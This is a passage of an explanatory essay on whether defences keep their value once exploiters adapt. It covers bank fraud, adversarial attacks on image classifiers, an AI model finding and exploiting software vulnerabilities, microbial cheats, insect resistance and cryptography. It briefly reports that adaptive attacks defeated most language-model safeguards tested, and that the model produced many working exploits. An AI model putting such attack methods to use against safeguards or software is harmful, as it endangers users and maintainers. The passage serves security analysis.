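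A similar shift happened within this second kind of fraud. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the account that will receive the money. This helps against criminals who pose as a solicitor or a bank and supply their own account details. Such scams made up over half of losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. The check doesn't protect customers from people who give their correct name but never intend to deliver what they promise, such as fake investment managers. Losses to these people rose 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million.

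### Defences of image classifiers

Researchers have run adaptive attacks on image classifiers, and because of the results they now expect any serious test to include such attacks. An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker can search for one by following the *gradient*, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's error.

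A defence can make this search fail without making the classifier more reliable. If it rounds each pixel's value, for instance, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. The harmful images still exist, but the usual search no longer finds them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect *obfuscated gradients* in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

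Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences that the ICLR machine-learning conference accepted for 2018. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier and the defence, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks that approximated the missing gradients, Athalye and his co-authors defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Under attack, four of the defences, tested on their own, left the classifier with zero accuracy.

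The attackers needed very little time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the conference that published the attacks took place three months after the one that published the defences. A first version of the attack paper had appeared in February 2018, before either conference.

The designers had all claimed strong results against adaptive attacks, so the failure lay in how they tested. Athalye and colleagues explain that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method will. Designers may also find it hard to put as much effort into breaking their own defence as into building it.

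The paper lists several signs that a test is too weak. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they could replace it with a picture of something else. If the simulated attacker still fails, the attack is faulty, and the test provides little evidence about the defence. An evaluator of a market's verification tool could likewise give test cheats every advantage and confirm that they sometimes get through.

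One approach held up better. In *adversarial training*, developers attack the classifier while they train it and correct its mistakes. They choose the classifier's settings, *θ*, to minimise the average of the largest error an attacker can cause:

min over *θ* of the average of [max over *δ* of *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*, *y*, *θ*)]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *δ* a change within the permitted limit and *ℓ* the classifier's error. The minimisation comes first and the attacker responds to it, so the training accounts for adaptation as performative risk does.

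With this defence, a classifier for small colour photographs labelled 47 percent of attacked images correctly, while an ordinary classifier labels about 95 percent correctly when nobody attacks it. The defence was also weaker against kinds of change that developers hadn't used in training, and in 2018 it was difficult to apply to large collections of detailed images.

In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues got around all thirteen of the newer defences they studied, although most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A 2025 follow-up by many of the same researchers found that most of the language-model safeguards they tested also failed against attacks designed for them.

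These counts show that even designers who ran their own adaptive tests often missed attacks that outsiders later found. They don't measure the failure rate of defences in general, because the researchers chose which defences to study, and in 2018 they left out two that came with mathematical proofs.

### AI that finds software vulnerabilities

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program. A tool that helps defenders find and repair vulnerabilities is equally useful to attackers. An early example is the *fuzzer*, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. When developers first used fuzzers on a large scale, some people feared that attackers would find flaws faster. Attackers did, but developers now routinely use fuzzers to protect important software.

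This history comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic staff on a model the company announced in April 2026. In about a month of testing, they used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Most of these await outside confirmation, but human reviewers checked 198 vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

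A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which suggested that the capability favoured defenders. But when the researchers repeated a test on flaws in Firefox, the new model produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts. The defenders' advantage shrank because the capability improved, before any attacker had adapted to it. Carlini and colleagues say they hadn't trained the model to do this, and attribute the change to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently.

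They still expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They argue that once security has reached a "new equilibrium", defenders will use these models to remove flaws before releasing new software. In the short term, attackers could gain more if AI companies release the models carelessly, and the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". Anthropic therefore gave the model first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, which it presents as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders.

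A head start helps only if defenders can repair flaws quickly. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Much of the delay comes from human review, because Anthropic has experts check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming developers. It gives developers up to 135 days before publishing details.

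Suppose defenders use a tool to find 2,000 flaws and can repair 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good tool six months later, 1,400 of those flaws will still be open. If defenders can repair 400 a month, they will have fixed all of them a month before attackers get the tool. The same head start is much more useful to defenders who can repair flaws faster, even if their tool is no better.

Some developers have come closer to the faster rate. In a later update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing the new model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that companies are releasing patched software much more quickly. But Mozilla has experienced security staff, which many volunteer projects lack, and a count of repairs doesn't show how long each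 one took.

Users must also install a repair before it protects them. A published repair can reveal where the flaw was. Anthropic's researchers found that the new model could turn flaws that were known but not yet widely repaired into working attacks. Faster repairs by developers may therefore leave slow users with less time than before to install them.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the forecast that defenders will have a long-run advantage, but the forecast has some support outside the company. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, describes "elements of a publicity stunt" in the limited release but also predicts that defenders will gain the advantage as flaws become easier to find. This is plausible if a program contains a limited number of flaws, because once the defender has repaired them all, an attacker will find nothing.

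In practice, defenders can repair only the flaws that current tools reveal. FFmpeg, a widely used piece of video software, is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, yet the new model found a vulnerability in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. Next year's models may likewise find flaws that today's miss. Defenders would then have to recheck old software whenever a better model appears, before attackers get the same model. Devices whose makers no longer issue updates would stay vulnerable.

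## Why some advantages survive adaptation

Some of the defences described so far kept much of their value after exploiters adapted. Chip cards still stop most counterfeiting, and hosts with varied egg signatures still seem to reject about half of cuckoo finch eggs. An advantage can last because cooperators keep changing too, or because exploiters can't adapt or gain little by doing so. Much of the evidence comes from bacteria and yeast, because researchers can watch them for hundreds of generations and compare them with matching populations that have no exploiters.

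### Cooperators that adapt back

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases *siderophores*, molecules that bind iron so that cells with the right receptor can absorb it. Making them takes resources, which a mutant that keeps the receptor but makes no siderophores can save by using its neighbours'. Producers can't easily keep siderophores from these cheats, because the molecules drift away from the cell that made them.

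In *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, O'Brien, Luján and colleagues (2017) tested whether producers could evolve a response to cheats. They kept six populations in which cheats made up 90 percent of the cells at the start of each round, and six without cheats. They divided each population into six patches and started the producers in each patch from a single colony. After the bacteria had grown, the researchers mixed the patches, killed the cheats with an antibiotic that the producers could survive, and picked producers at random to found the next round. Patches where cheats had done less damage contained more producers, so they supplied more of the founders.

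After about 190 generations, the researchers competed each population against its ancestor. Producers that had evolved among cheats did better than those that had evolved without them, but only when cheats were present. They also grew as well on their own as the other producers did, so the defence had no obvious drawback.

Most evolved populations were less fit than their ancestor, and those that had evolved among cheats avoided this loss of fitness only when cheats were present. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that founding each patch from a single colony let harmful mutations build up. The researchers added the same cheat strain again in every round, so the cheats had almost no chance to evolve a response.

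Producers that had evolved among cheats made less of their main siderophore. In three of the six populations, a new type took over that also made more pyocyanin, a toxin that helps to free iron. Cheats might be able to exploit this defence too, since adding pyocyanin to separate cultures helped siderophore cheats more than it helped producers. O'Brien and colleagues think pyocyanin takes so little to make that a cell would gain almost nothing by not making its own, but they don't rule out pyocyanin cheats evolving in the long run.

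*Coevolution between cooperators and cheats in a microbial system* (Zhang, Buckling and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment in which both sides could adapt. Some cells of a related bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, form a film at the surface of a liquid, where they get more oxygen. Others live in the liquid below but can invade the film and weaken it. Film-formers became better at resisting invasion while invaders became better at invading. Each type did better against opponents from its past than against opponents from its future, as in an escalating arms race. If film-formers had stopped improving, they would have become easier to invade.

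Cooperators do better when each new population has few founders, because the founders are then more likely to be close relatives that share the benefits with each other. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, cut populations of film-forming bacteria back every four days, leaving between a thousand and a hundred million cells. Cheats became more common when more cells survived. O'Brien and colleagues founded every patch from one colony, so their results may not apply to populations that mix freely.

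Cooperators can also escape by switching to a shared product that existing cheats can't use. Stilwell, Lowe and Buckling (2018), in *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, studied two strains whose siderophores need different receptors. Cheats outcompeted the producer they had descended from but lost to the other producer. When only one producer's cheat was present, the other producer took over all six populations. When both kinds of cheat were present in a well-mixed liquid, both producers lost. A new siderophore, like a new tag, therefore protects cooperators only until cheats that can use it appear.

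Cooperators may not always benefit from eliminating cheats. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) models competing groups in which cheats reproduce faster, while groups with relatively more cooperators are less likely to die out. Fast-breeding cheats help a small population grow out of danger of extinction, after which cooperators can thrive. The benefit disappears if a group's survival doesn't depend on how it compares with other groups. These cheats breed quickly even without cooperators, so the result may not extend to exploiters that depend entirely on their victims.

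### Keeping part of the benefit

Cooperators can withstand cheats without detecting them if they keep enough of what they produce. Suppose a cell uses 2 units of energy to release food worth 100 units, and nearly all of the food drifts away to a large population. A cell that keeps 1 percent recovers 1 unit and does worse than a cheat that produces nothing, but a cell that keeps 3 percent recovers 3 units and does better than the cheat. A disguise wouldn't help the cheat, because a cell has to produce food to get the share that producers keep.

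Baker's yeast can't absorb sucrose directly, so it makes an enzyme that splits the sucrose into simpler sugars just outside the cell membrane. The cell keeps about 1 percent of these sugars, and the rest drift away. *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden, 2009) describes this as a *snowdrift game*, in which cooperating is the better choice when most others cheat. When producers are rare, sugar is scarce, and even the small share that each producer keeps gives it an advantage. When producers are common, sugar is plentiful, and cheats do better because they don't make the enzyme. The two types can therefore coexist.

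In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, Raj and Saini (2024) let producers and cheats evolve together. The two started in equal numbers, but after a day on sucrose cheats outnumbered producers by about seven to three. Over 200 generations the producers recovered in all six lines and ended up outnumbering the cheats by about the same ratio. In every line, the producers had gained extra copies of stretches of DNA that include genes for carrying sugar into the cell. Raj and Saini infer that the producers were catching more of their sugar before it drifted away, although biologists only partly understand what these genes do.

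Evolved cheats did not do measurably better against the original producers than the original cheats had. Extra sugar carriers would presumably help cheats too, so a longer experiment might have ended differently.

But the producers probably didn't improve in response to the cheats. Raj and Saini also grew producers alone on sucrose for 200 generations, and these did about as well against the original cheats as producers that had evolved alongside cheats. Cooperators can therefore gain protection as a by-product of adapting to something else. In this case they also protected themselves by sharing less, so the population may have kept its cooperators but lost some of the benefit of cooperation.

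A cheat may also lose a private benefit if one gene controls both cooperation and something the cell needs for itself. Many bacteria use *quorum sensing*, in which cells release signal molecules and begin certain activities, many of them shared, once enough signal has built up. In *Protist predation can favour cooperation within bacterial species*, Friman, Diggle and Buckling (2013) exposed *P. aeruginosa* to a single-celled predator. Bacteria with working signals survived better than mutants without them, apparently because they formed films that were harder to eat. The mutants weren't protected even when they lived among normal cells, so a mutant that stopped signalling saved the effort of cooperating but was more likely to be eaten.

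Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012) write in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* that such links between cooperation and private traits don't seem to be common in microbes. They found that cheats can face a different obstacle when the whole population has to adapt to new surroundings. They mixed *P. fluorescens* siderophore producers with cheats in an unfamiliar medium. Over 48 hours, too short a time for useful mutations to spread, cheats became more common whether they started as half of the population or as one cell in 10,000. Over about 40 generations, cheats that started at one in a thousand or fewer declined, while those that started common spread.

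Useful mutations are more likely to arise in the larger group. If one cell in a thousand is a cheat, the next useful mutation will occur in a producer 999 times out of 1,000, and that producer's descendants may then outgrow the cheats. From a two-day trial, researchers would have wrongly predicted that rare cheats would win. The same effect protects any majority, so a few cooperators would also find it harder to invade a population of cheats.

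Private benefits can also undermine cooperation. *Shifts from cooperative to individual-based predation defense* describes bacteria that first defended themselves against predators with a shared toxin. Filament-shaped bacteria, which have their own defence, soon took over. In the study's simulations, cheats that made no toxin also ended the shared defence, but far more slowly. A good private alternative may therefore be a greater threat to cooperators than exploiters are.

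### Resistance that helps the neighbours

Bacteria evolve resistance to ordinary antibiotics because a resistant cell survives while its neighbours die. Some researchers hope to avoid this with drugs that block substances bacteria share, such as siderophores or the polymers that hold a biofilm together. Here the cooperators are the bacteria, and the researchers want to use cheating among them to protect the patient.

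Suppose a drug stops every cell from making a shared polymer. A mutant that resists the drug makes the polymer again, which reduces its own growth by 1 unit but adds 3 units to the growth of every cell nearby, including the mutant. The mutant gains 2 units overall, but its sensitive neighbours gain 3 and outgrow it, so resistance stays rare. Lissens, Joos and colleagues (2022) set out this argument in *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* and propose a way to screen for suitable drugs.

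The most direct test they cite is *Inhibiting bacterial cooperation is an evolutionarily robust anti-biofilm strategy* (Dieltjens, Appermans and colleagues, 2020), which studied films of *Salmonella*. On its own, a mutant that made little polymer formed films with 76 percent fewer cells. In mixed films, it outcompeted normal cells at every starting ratio. When normal cells started at 10 percent, the researchers could no longer detect any after 17 days.

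Dieltjens and colleagues treated normal *Salmonella* with a drug that blocks production of the polymer. The bacteria did not evolve resistance to it in 40 days, although they quickly evolved resistance to conventional antimicrobials in the same experiment. When the researchers mixed a resistant strain with a susceptible one and applied the drug, the susceptible strain outcompeted the resistant one. This supports the proposed mechanism better than the absence of resistance alone would. However, the evolution experiment had only three parallel populations for each dose, and its conditions were closer to those in a food factory than in a patient. The drug also came from the researchers' own laboratory, and three of them later worked on the review that recommends this approach.

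The mechanism fails if resistance benefits the resistant cell itself. Lissens and colleagues describe two drugs to which resistance did spread:

- Flucytosine blocks production of a siderophore but probably also disrupts the cell's RNA. A resistant cell therefore avoids damage that its neighbours still suffer.
- Furanone C-30 interferes with quorum sensing, which also controls an enzyme that *P. aeruginosa* uses inside the cell to feed on a compound called adenosine. When adenosine was the only food, mutants that pumped the drug out could grow while their neighbours struggled.

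Resistance to furanone C-30 could make an infection worse. *Quorum Quenching and Quorum-Sensing Interference in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* describes a mutant that harmed worms more when the drug was present. Some bacteria may also escape such drugs without evolving resistance. *Contribution of the infection ecosystem and biogeography to antibiotic failure in vivo* rejects the label "evolution proof" for drugs against quorum sensing and notes that mutants with defective signalling already arise often at some infection sites.

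Laboratory media can favour either outcome, so Yang and Defoirdt (2024), in *Weak selection for resistance to quorum sensing inhibition*, studied infections of live brine shrimp. They mixed two strains of the bacterium *Vibrio campbellii* instead of using a drug. A mutant that couldn't respond to signals represented a sensitive cell under a perfect drug, and the normal strain represented a fully resistant cell.

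When the resistant strain started at about 1 percent, it remained rare for up to 35 cycles of infection. When it started at 50 percent, it reached 100 percent within 18 cycles. Even then it spread much more slowly than resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, which rose from 1 percent to 100 percent in two cycles. Yang and Defoirdt conclude that inside a host, or on the way to the next one, signalling probably matters more for the cell's private benefit than for shared benefits.

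Resistance could already be common when doctors first use such a drug, because earlier treatment with antibiotics may have favoured bacteria that pump out many different chemicals, including the new drug. A real drug may also have side effects on bacterial growth, which would speed up resistance. A later commentary, *Resistance to quorum sensing inhibition spreads more slowly during host infection* (Defoirdt, 2025), claims only that resistance will spread more slowly than it does with antibiotics. This is easier to defend than "evolution-proof", and slower resistance could still be very valuable to patients.

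### Keeping resistance rare

Farmers have tried to keep resistance rare. Since 1996 they have grown crops with genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, which make the plants poisonous to certain insects. Regulators in several countries require or recommend a *refuge*, an area of ordinary plants nearby where insects without resistance can survive. The few resistant insects from the Bt field then mostly mate with insects from the refuge. If an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive on the Bt crop, the offspring of these matings die there because they have only one.

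Suppose an insect needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive, and one gene copy in a thousand confers resistance, so that one insect in a million has two such copies. Without a refuge, only these insects survive, and all their offspring are resistant. If a tenth of the insects grow up in a refuge and all the survivors mate at random, the resistance gene takes almost 120 generations to reach half of all copies. If one copy were enough for an insect to survive, the gene would pass the halfway mark in four generations, even with the refuge.

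In practice the results have been mixed. In 2023 the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and two colleagues reviewed the first 25 years of Bt crops. They counted 73 cases, each covering one pest species, one toxin and one country.

| Outcome by 2020 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Resistance that made the crop less effective in the field | 26 |
| Early signs of resistance, without evidence of a less effective crop | 17 |
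| No loss of susceptibility | 30 |

By 2005, the first group had only three cases. We can't tell from the count how much refuges helped, because the cases also differ in how insects inherit resistance and in how long farmers had grown the crop.

The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, allows a closer comparison. In Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, it remained susceptible to Bt cotton for a decade. Farmers and officials then added mass releases of sterile moths, and in 2018 the American government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton. In India, where farmers planted few refuges, the bollworm evolved resistance first to cotton with one Bt toxin and then to cotton with two. In China's Yangtze valley, resistance declined after farmers began planting hybrid seed, a quarter of which produced ordinary cotton plants. These plants formed a refuge within each field, so farmers did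 not have to set land aside.

Refuges are less effective when the crop's dose of toxin is too low. Bt maize aimed at the western corn rootworm didn't kill all the insects with partial resistance, and farmers in Iowa were seeing serious damage by 2009. Refuges also depend on cooperation among farmers. A farmer who plants one loses some of the harvest to insects, while the whole district benefits from delayed resistance. Each farmer is therefore tempted to rely on the neighbours' refuges, so the defence can fail because farmers exploit one another.

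### Attacks that take too much work

In cryptography, a small amount of extra work for the defender can create an enormous amount for the attacker. A cipher key is a string of *bits*, each either 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. If an attacker knows the cipher, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, but has no better method than trying every key, the search at a trillion keys per second takes this long:

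| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 20 hours |
| 57 bits | 40 hours |
| 64 bits | 7 months |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 11 billion billion years |

The cipher that the American government adopted as its standard in 1977 used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The cipher's successor, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits. If attackers' computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take 144 years for a 128-bit key to become as easy to find as a 56-bit key is now. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys squares the number of possible keys but increases the number of processing rounds in AES only from 10 to 14, which is about 40 percent more work for the defender.

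Unlike most biological defences, encryption can hold however many attackers try to break it. A guess that is closer to the right key reveals no more of the message, so attackers can't improve step by step, as cuckoos do when their eggs evolve to look more like their hosts' eggs. But the advantage lasts only if nobody finds a method much faster than trying every key, and nobody has proved that such a method is impossible for the ciphers in common use.

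Better algorithms have already overturned some confident estimates. RSA, a widely used system for encrypting and signing messages, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. In 1977 its inventors published a challenge with a 129-digit number, and one of them estimated that solving it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers solved it in 1994 after less than a year of work, using faster computers and much better algorithms.

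In the same year, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently. In a simple version of his method, doubling the length of the number multiplies the work by only about eight, so longer keys would be a poor defence. Ciphers such as AES are less exposed. The best known quantum search reduces the work for a 128-bit key to roughly that for a 64-bit key, and doubling the key's length brings the work back to its original level.

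The American standards agency NIST published its first standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers in 2024. One candidate, SIKE, had withstood years of study before two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a better method appears. A cipher that is broken after 20 years is therefore adequate for a payment, but not for a secret that must be kept for 50 years.

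Exploiters can also bypass the cipher, as criminals do when they trick customers into revealing their passcodes. In the imagined market, a digital signature could stop a cheat from forging a warehouse record, but not from renting stock for the day of the check. Cryptography gives cooperators a lasting advantage only for claims that a key can verify.

### Channels that cooperators can ignore

*Cheap talk* is communication that takes no effort or resources to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Dafoe and colleagues' case for it depends on listeners being free to ignore it. This freedom protects listeners in the same way that refusing to deal protected traders in the trading example.

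Listeners can limit their long-run loss by ignoring a channel, but that doesn't preserve their gain from it. Liars, like mimics of cleaner fish, can become just common enough to take almost all the benefit without giving anyone a reason to stop listening. If they become any more common, honest senders lose their audience.

The argument also assumes that listeners know when a channel has become harmful. Suppose an honest message is worth 1 to the listener, a lie is worth -12, and one message in ten is a lie. The listener then loses 0.3 per message on average. But after ten messages, about 35 percent of listeners will have received no lies, and to them the channel will look entirely beneficial. Pooling reports would help listeners notice the harm, as it does with spam.

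Noticing can take even longer when the harm is delayed, as when someone learns only after months that an investment manager was a fraud. Suppose a listener gains 1 a month from a channel for ten months, then loses 3 a month once exploiters arrive. A listener who stops after two bad months is still ahead by 4, but one who takes five months to notice ends up 5 behind, worse off than if the channel had never existed.

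Leaving may also be harder than the argument assumes. Someone whose employer and bank communicate only by email can't ignore email, even if many of the messages are lies. And if a person can lose their savings by believing a single lie, ignoring later messages comes too late to protect them.

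## Whether the long-run equilibrium should decide

Because so many defences weaken once exploiters respond, it is tempting to judge a capability only by the state it eventually leads to. The argument for this long-run standard has four premises:

1. Exploiters will adapt to the capability.
2. The gains at first deployment therefore reveal little about later gains.
3. The two sides will eventually reach an equilibrium.
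4. Whatever happens before then matters little.

If all four are true, an evaluator should choose by the advantage at the long-run equilibrium and ignore both the first-deployment advantage and the discounted sum.

If an equilibrium will arrive and the time before it matters little, the long-run equilibrium should decide, however well early gains predict later ones. The two claims about adaptation show only that a first trial is a poor substitute for a long-run estimate. Someone could accept both and still care about what happens before the equilibrium arrives.

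### How likely exploiters are to adapt

Exploiters are likely to adapt partly because there are so many of them. Suppose a hundred exploiters separately look for a way past a check, and each has a 3 percent chance of finding one in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 95 percent, and the others can then copy the method.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses a broader claim, Nick Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. This would mean that if a useful disguise is possible, somebody will eventually make it.

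The conjecture covers only what is possible, though, and it has no time limit. Sandberg's own examples include the helicopter, which appeared a few centuries after Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew. A check that lasted that long would be good enough for nearly any purpose.

Regulators could try to stop exploiters from adapting. Sandberg finds that bans on a technology can work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want the technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. Most ways of beating a check are cheap, private and profitable, so bans probably won't prevent many of them.

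Large numbers can help cooperators too. Sandberg points out that a protective technology may need only one funder who recognises its value, even if all the others wrongly reject it. Cooperators may therefore be able to respond after exploiters adapt.

### Early results that are too pessimistic

As the trading example showed, we can't judge later gains by early ones. Early results can understate later gains, although the usual worry is that they overstate them.

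Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens to attack and defence when both sides invest more. In one of their models, a piece of software has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs *D* of them at random. If neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker has on average *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws left to use.

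Suppose the software has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 before a new tool arrives.

| | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws left to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Only the defender has the tool | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Both have it | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Both have a better version | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Both have a much better version | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Both have a version that finds everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |

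When first deployed, the tool removes one usable flaw. Once attackers have it too, they have seven more usable flaws than before, and an evaluator who stopped there would conclude that the tool had backfired. But if both sides' tools keep improving, the number of usable flaws eventually falls to zero, a gain nine times as large as the first.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. When both sides invest little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can exploit the ones the defender missed, but the defender covers almost every flaw once both invest heavily.

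Their model of a land invasion has the same pattern. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for 10,000 soldiers from either side, and attackers lose two soldiers for each defender they face. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. If each side has 20,000 soldiers, the defender has 2,000 at each crossing. The attacker sends 10,000 to each of two crossings, loses 4,000 at each and gets 12,000 through. If each side has 50,000, the defender has 5,000 at every crossing and no attackers get through.

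Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full coverage of a point stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points.

They doubt that a warship relying on interceptor missiles could achieve full coverage, because the interceptors would interfere with each other. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor that works 80 percent of the time, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Growth in the number of missiles and interceptors then favours the attacker at every level.

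To cover software fully, defenders must also find most of the flaws, and find them faster than developers introduce new ones. If that happens, the model supports the forecast by Anthropic staff that AI tools for finding vulnerabilities will favour defenders in the long run. Defenders could also do better in the short run than the table shows, because two sides with similar tools may find the same flaws, and a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has repaired it.

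This is good evidence against relying on early results, but it also creates a problem for the long-run standard. A forecaster who expects tools to stop improving when they find half of all flaws will predict an equilibrium in which defenders are worse off, while one who expects tools to find every flaw will predict an equilibrium in which defenders are better off.

### Equilibria that may never arrive

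In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided players can randomise. Selection and learning also tend to move populations away from less successful behaviour. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a population to reach an equilibrium, but Nash's proof guarantees only that one exists.

Cycles are a fairly small problem for the long-run standard, because an evaluator can use the average over the cycle instead.

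The standard is harder to apply when there are several equilibria. Trivedi and colleagues cite threshold models, such as one that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, in which a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Imagine a hundred traders who will each deal honestly if enough others do. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first trader's honesty brings in the second, the two of them bring in the third, and eventually all hundred are honest. But if the second trader needs two others instead of one, the process stops after the first trader, and the other 99 go on cheating. An evaluator who had measured these traders almost perfectly could still predict the wrong equilibrium.

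A supporter of the standard could weight each equilibrium by its probability. A capability with a 70 percent chance of a lasting gain of 2 and a 30 percent chance of a lasting loss of 3 would have an expected value of 0.5. But the probabilities depend on the path to equilibrium, so the evaluator would still have to study that path.

New capabilities may also arrive before a system reaches equilibrium, which Trivedi and colleagues describe as "itself a moving target". Suppose a market closes half the remaining distance to its equilibrium every five years, and a new capability changes that equilibrium every three. About two-thirds of the distance will remain each time the equilibrium changes, so the market will always be in transition. The two sides may also move at very different speeds. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system within days, while organisations may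 take months and laws or customs can take years.

They therefore define cooperation as the process by which a society keeps selecting good equilibria and avoiding bad ones as circumstances change. This definition suits a world that never settles, but a process is harder to measure than a payoff. They propose testing AI systems against opponents that adapt strategically to them. Designers of such a test would have to decide how the opponents learn, how deeply each side models the other and which kind of equilibrium the test should approximate. They would also have to make scores comparable between runs. According to Trivedi and colleagues, no existing method does all of this.

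### What a temporary gain is worth

Whether a permanent effect eventually outweighs a temporary one depends on how much weight we give later years. The case for ignoring the time before equilibrium relies on the claim that it must.

Suppose a capability brings cooperators a gain of 1 a year for *T* years, followed by a loss of 0.1 a year forever. If *r* is the annual discount rate, the gain outweighs the loss when *T* is greater than ln(1.1)/ln(1 + *r*).

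| Discount rate | How long the gain must last |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 2 years |
| 1% | 9.6 years |
| 0.1% | 95 years |
| 0% | No finite period is long enough |

This capability fails the long-run standard in every row, even if the gain lasts a century. The discounted sum gives the same answer only when the gain is too short to outweigh the later loss at the given discount rate. At a rate of zero, the result also depends on the loss being permanent, because it would take a hundred years of loss to cancel ten years of gain.

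Impatience is a poor reason for discounting later losses. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". A trader may reasonably accept a later loss of her own in return for a gain now, but her impatience doesn't justify a loss that falls on traders who enter the market twenty years later.

Economists also discount future money because they expect people to be richer in the future, so losing a dollar will hurt less. That reason doesn't apply if the payoffs already measure how well off people are.

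Uncertainty about whether the loss will last is a better reason to discount later years. A new capability may replace the old one, or cooperators may find another defence. Suppose the yearly loss is a tenth of the earlier yearly gain and has a one-in-twenty chance of ending each year. It will then last 20 years on average, so two years of gain make up for the expected loss, even if a year's loss counts the same whenever it happens. Defences and counter-adaptations have often replaced one another, so some discounting of this kind seems justified.

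The loss could also grow, for example because more people come to depend on the capability. At a 5 percent discount rate, if the loss starts at 0.1 and grows by 3 percent a year, the gain must last about 4.6 years instead of 2. If the loss grows by 5 percent a year, no finite gain is enough.

A loss is more likely to last if nobody can withdraw the capability. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in its course that decisions to publish research or deploy a technology are often irreversible, and advises researchers to err on the side of caution. If people could withdraw a capability as soon as it became harmful, nearly any early gain would be worth having.

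Some early gains are irreversible too. If a vaccine works for ten years before the virus evolves around it, the people it saved in those years stay saved. Early losses can also be irreversible. Trivedi and colleagues make a similar point against the view that competition will produce cooperation without deliberate design. They argue that selection favours cooperation only if it can work before the damage accumulates and people can identify their partners and punish bad ones.

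Early gains can also determine which equilibrium follows. In the trading example, nobody used even a perfect check when nine in ten partners were exploiting. Suppose a year of subsidies for honest partners brings the exploiting share down to seven in ten. A cooperator who checks then earns 1.4, compared with 1 for refusing, so checking spreads and the market can move to the equilibrium where cooperators earn 3. One year of subsidies then leads to a permanent gain of 2. The long-run advantage includes this gain, but even an evaluator who cares only about the equilibrium has to trace the path that leads there to discover it.

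### The order in which technologies arrive

Changing the order in which technologies arrive can prevent harm even if it has no effect on the final outcome. Suppose 10,000 people a year die in car crashes without seat belts and 5,000 die with them. If seat belts arrive 5 years after fast cars instead of 30, they save an extra 125,000 lives, even though in the long run everyone has both cars and belts either way.

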